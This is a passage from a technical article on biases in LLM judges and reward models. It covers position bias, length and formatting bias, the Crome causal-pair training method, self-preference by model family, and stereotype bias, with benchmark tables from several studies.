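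Random errors can also make a judge's verdict flip when the order of the responses is swapped. But if a judge picks response A with probability p, independently in each order, its verdict flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran the test on judges from four open model families. The judges' verdicts flipped on 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma 2's on 78.8%, so chance can't be the whole explanation.

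Other judges do better, but none is free of the problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average error of 31.4% across eight judges after swapping, and 24.4% for the best one. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset. The direction and size of the bias also vary between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared judges on the same summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on order, and chose the second summary both times in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts, and they leaned much less to one side.

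*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias appears mostly when two responses are close in quality, so part of the variation comes from the test pairs. It also found that a judge's overall flip rate only weakly predicts how well the judge ranks responses. Developers should therefore run the swap test on the kind of responses they need to rank.

Whitehouse and colleagues used the test to compare ways of training J1. These are the results on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer:

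| Judge | Reads | Verdict flips, or scores tie | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | pairs | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| J1 8B, one random order per pair | pairs | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| J1 8B, both orders | pairs | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| J1 8B, rewarded only if right in both orders | pairs | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| J1 70B, both orders | pairs | 21.9% | 61.2% |
| J1 8B | one response | 9.4% | 53.8% |
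| J1 70B | one response | 13.7% | 65.0% |

A judge that scores each response separately can't be affected by their order, but it can give both the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues report inconsistencies of up to 20% for their best pairwise judge and ties as low as 9% for the separate scorer, but the first figure comes from the 70-billion-parameter model and the second from the 8-billion one. When both judges have 70 billion parameters, the pairwise judge's inconsistency rate is 21.9% and the separate scorer's tie rate is 13.7% on this benchmark. On JudgeBench, the rates are 20.6% and 16.6%.

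The last column also overstates the benefit of separate scoring, because it counts every flip and every tie as an error. If a coin toss settles the ties, the larger separate scorer is right about 72% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the pairwise judge run once in a single order. The practical difference is that ties are visible, while detecting a verdict that depends on order requires running the pair again with the order swapped.

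Training on both orders of each response pair hardly changed the flip rate on this test, while rewarding consistency lowered it by eight points. Without retraining, a developer can run the judge on both orders and average the results. However, Awuni and colleagues point out that this turns every flipped pair into a tie, which discards any real preference the judge had.

Scoring responses one at a time doesn't remove every effect of order. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option around within multiple-choice questions and found that five scalar reward models favoured some positions, with deviations of 2% to 28%. The order of the criteria in a written rubric can also affect a judge's scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased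 judge.

### Length and style

A preference for elaborate answers can come directly from the labels. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork team's earlier preference data. When only one of the two responses used a list, that response was the one chosen 65.5% of the time. A model that learns to prefer lists will therefore get many training pairs right without judging their content.

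Testing for this requires varying style independently of quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For prompts about general knowledge, for instance, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with factual errors. GPT-4o also rewrote both responses to each prompt in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

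Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The Easy score is accuracy on the three in which the correct response is more elaborate, the Normal score is accuracy on the three in which the styles match, and the Hard score is accuracy on the three in which the incorrect response is more elaborate. A model that always picked the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100 on Easy, 50 on Normal and 0 on Hard.

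| Model, tested in 2024 | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of nearly 40 models, but it did worse than chance on the Hard comparisons, where the correct answer is plainer than the wrong one. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

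Average scores have risen a lot since then. The better models described earlier, such as J1's larger judge, score about 82 to 87, and DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, scored 88.6 in 2025 when Whitehouse and colleagues prompted it to judge. But an average can hide a strong bias. *PaTaRM*'s scalar models, for example, did far worse on Hard than on Easy, so a developer should ask for the separate scores.

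A benchmark that doesn't control for a bias can give higher scores to models that have it. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, this favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for length can leave it biased against long responses. Fein and colleagues gave reward models an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or a padded version of the same answer (about 480 words). A model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model picked it more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, picked it less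 often when it was padded, so they sometimes chose a wrong answer because the right one was long.

Fein and colleagues corrected both errors without retraining. They took h, the list of numbers from which a scalar model computes its score, averaged it over padded answers and over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from every response:

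h − (p · h)p

In a best-of-64 test, the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt weakened from an average strength of 0.10 to 0.04. The selected answers won more length-corrected comparisons for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique reduced the models' bias against hedged answers, but it failed for their bias toward answers that agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, because removing the direction associated with that bias also removed useful agreement.

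### Training on pairs that differ in one respect

This correction requires the developer to know which bias to look for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Crome that avoids this requirement. It specifies what should affect the score and teaches the model to ignore everything else.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question and its answers and lists the attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
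2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a causal pair, in which the better version is the chosen response.
3. The program also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, however long or tidy it is, so the label is a tie. Srivastava and colleagues call these neutral pairs.
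4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the program keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

Rewriting a response to change one attribute usually changes others too. Making an explanation clearer often makes it longer, so training on causal pairs alone could still teach the model to reward length. Some of the neutral pairs counter this by reusing the same two versions with an unrelated question. The longer version is labeled better for the original question but tied for the unrelated one, so length alone can't explain the labels.

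Causal pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss. If d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is

−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This term is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The paper's printed formula subtracts it from the total loss, which would push tied scores apart, so a working version has to add it.

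Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and compared the results with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the average scores on RewardBench:

| Starting model | Type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | scalar | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | comparator | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | scalar | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
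| Qwen 2.5 7B | comparator | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |

Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. The scalar Gemma model's safety score rose from 69.3 to 84.1, while its score on ordinary chat fell from 97.3 to 96.3. Crome's comparator did better than RRM's on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning of a test item unchanged. This is more direct evidence that Crome's comparator relies less on surface features.

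In best-of-N tests, GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome selected with those that an ordinarily trained model selected. Crome's answer won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% with four candidates, and won 45% and lost 22% with 32. The rest were ties. Excluding ties, Crome won about two-thirds of comparisons at both sizes, so the wider margin at 32 reflects fewer ties.

Some of the gain probably comes from Gemini's knowledge. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote the pairs instead, the comparator scored 85.2, which is still well above ordinary training, but its lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Causal pairs without neutral ones gave the weakest results of the variants tested, which supports the idea that a model has to learn what to ignore as well as what to reward.

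### What if people like long, well-formatted answers?

People often prefer elaborate answers, so removing a preference model's bias toward them could make it agree with people less. The votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations showed this preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave ten models four extra inputs, including the response's length and whether it was a refusal. The models then predicted human choices better, although the result doesn't show how much length contributed.

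Correcting for length can also lower accuracy on some comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods raised Hard scores on RM-Bench but consistently lowered Easy ones. If better answers tend to be longer in everyday use, a model that ignores length lacks useful information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the objection most directly. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They then trained four reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature always lost. The table shows the change in how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people.

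| Exaggerated feature | Change in disagreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists and other structure | +4.7 |

The objection seems right about lists. Before the correction, the reward models favoured them about as often as people did, so there was no excess to remove. It is wrong about vagueness and jargon, which the models favoured far more than people did. With only 100 pairs per feature, the three smaller changes could be due to chance, so it is still unclear whether length should be corrected.

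A mild human preference can also become a problem once a policy trains on it. If people choose a list two times out of three, a policy that earns more reward for every list may use one in every answer. People who like tidy answers still want them to be correct. Fein and colleagues therefore accept scores that depend on length, as long as length alone never makes a model prefer an incorrect answer.

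The best target is therefore the rate at which people prefer a feature, measured on pairs that differ in little else. That rate depends on the task. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that people judging summaries cared most about whether they kept the intent and formality of the original. When GPT-4o was asked to write summaries that deserved higher marks, it mainly made them longer. A developer can also leave the preference model unchanged and adjust the policy's reward for length, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3.

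### The judge's own model family

GPT-4 rated its own answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o did the same in Tulu 3's data. A judge may score its own answers highly because it favours familiar text or because the answers are good, and a test for bias has to separate the two explanations.

Awuni and colleagues kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. Judges from four model families compared responses from the same four families, but no judge saw responses it had written itself. A response earned 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 when the verdict changed with the order of the responses. The third column of figures is the lift, the extra support a family's responses get from the judge in that family.

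| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three | Lift | Own judge's support for it, minus that judge's support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, but the last column, the more obvious measure, misleadingly makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst. Controlling for human verdicts didn't shrink the effect. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. On average, judges gave each token of a response from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Accounting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%.

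Commercial judges can also favor their own responses. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of more than 5,000 responses from nine models and estimated how far each judge departed from them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lift from self-bias was 3.8 points for a Gemma judge, 2.6 for a Llama judge and −2.8 for a Qwen judge. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) concludes that self-bias isn't a major source of error in its legal tasks. The effect is usually small and sometimes absent, so developers have to measure it for each judge they use.

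Even a small lift matters in a dataset rated by one judge, because it always favours the same models. Suppose 10,000 pairs each contain two equally good responses, one from the judge's family. If the lift were 6.7 percentage points, the average Awuni and colleagues found, that family would win about 5,670 pairs instead of 5,000. A preference model trained on these pairs could pick up the pattern, since Fein and colleagues found that scalar reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations they reported averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

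The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the models that write the responses. Otherwise, a developer can use judges from several families. In a comparison between a Qwen and a Yi response, the preferences of a Qwen judge and a Yi judge roughly cancel, but this doesn't work for a response from a family with no judge on the panel. The choice of judges can matter a good deal. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, using different panels changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four families.

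### Social bias

A reward model can also prefer responses that repeat stereotypes about social groups. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five models from 2024 with high RewardBench scores. For each of 2,123 short contexts, a model scored one continuation that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model preferred the one against the stereotype this often:

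| Subject of the stereotype | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Religion | 60% |
| Race | 57% |
| Profession | 42% |
| Gender | 36% |
| All pairs | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel. All five models favoured gender stereotypes, and four favoured stereotypes about professions.

A model can rank high on a benchmark and still be biased. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be due to chance). The first two correlations largely reflect differences between model families. Within a family, higher-ranked models were no better at avoiding these stereotypes, so the choice of starting model may matter more than the benchmark score.

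Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female, but it favored gender stereotypes more than the other four models did. The Skywork model chose the female version only 27% of the time, but 39% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion. A developer should therefore test with the same prompt format the finished system will use.

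Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't try to remove these biases, but one of their checks shows how a correction could go wrong. They also paired each stereotypical continuation with an irrelevant sentence. Four of the models chose the relevant continuation in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56%, although this preference reversed under a more explicit prompt. A model like that, used for best-of-N, could choose an answer that ignores the question over a useful one, so any attempt to reduce social bias also needs a check on relevance.
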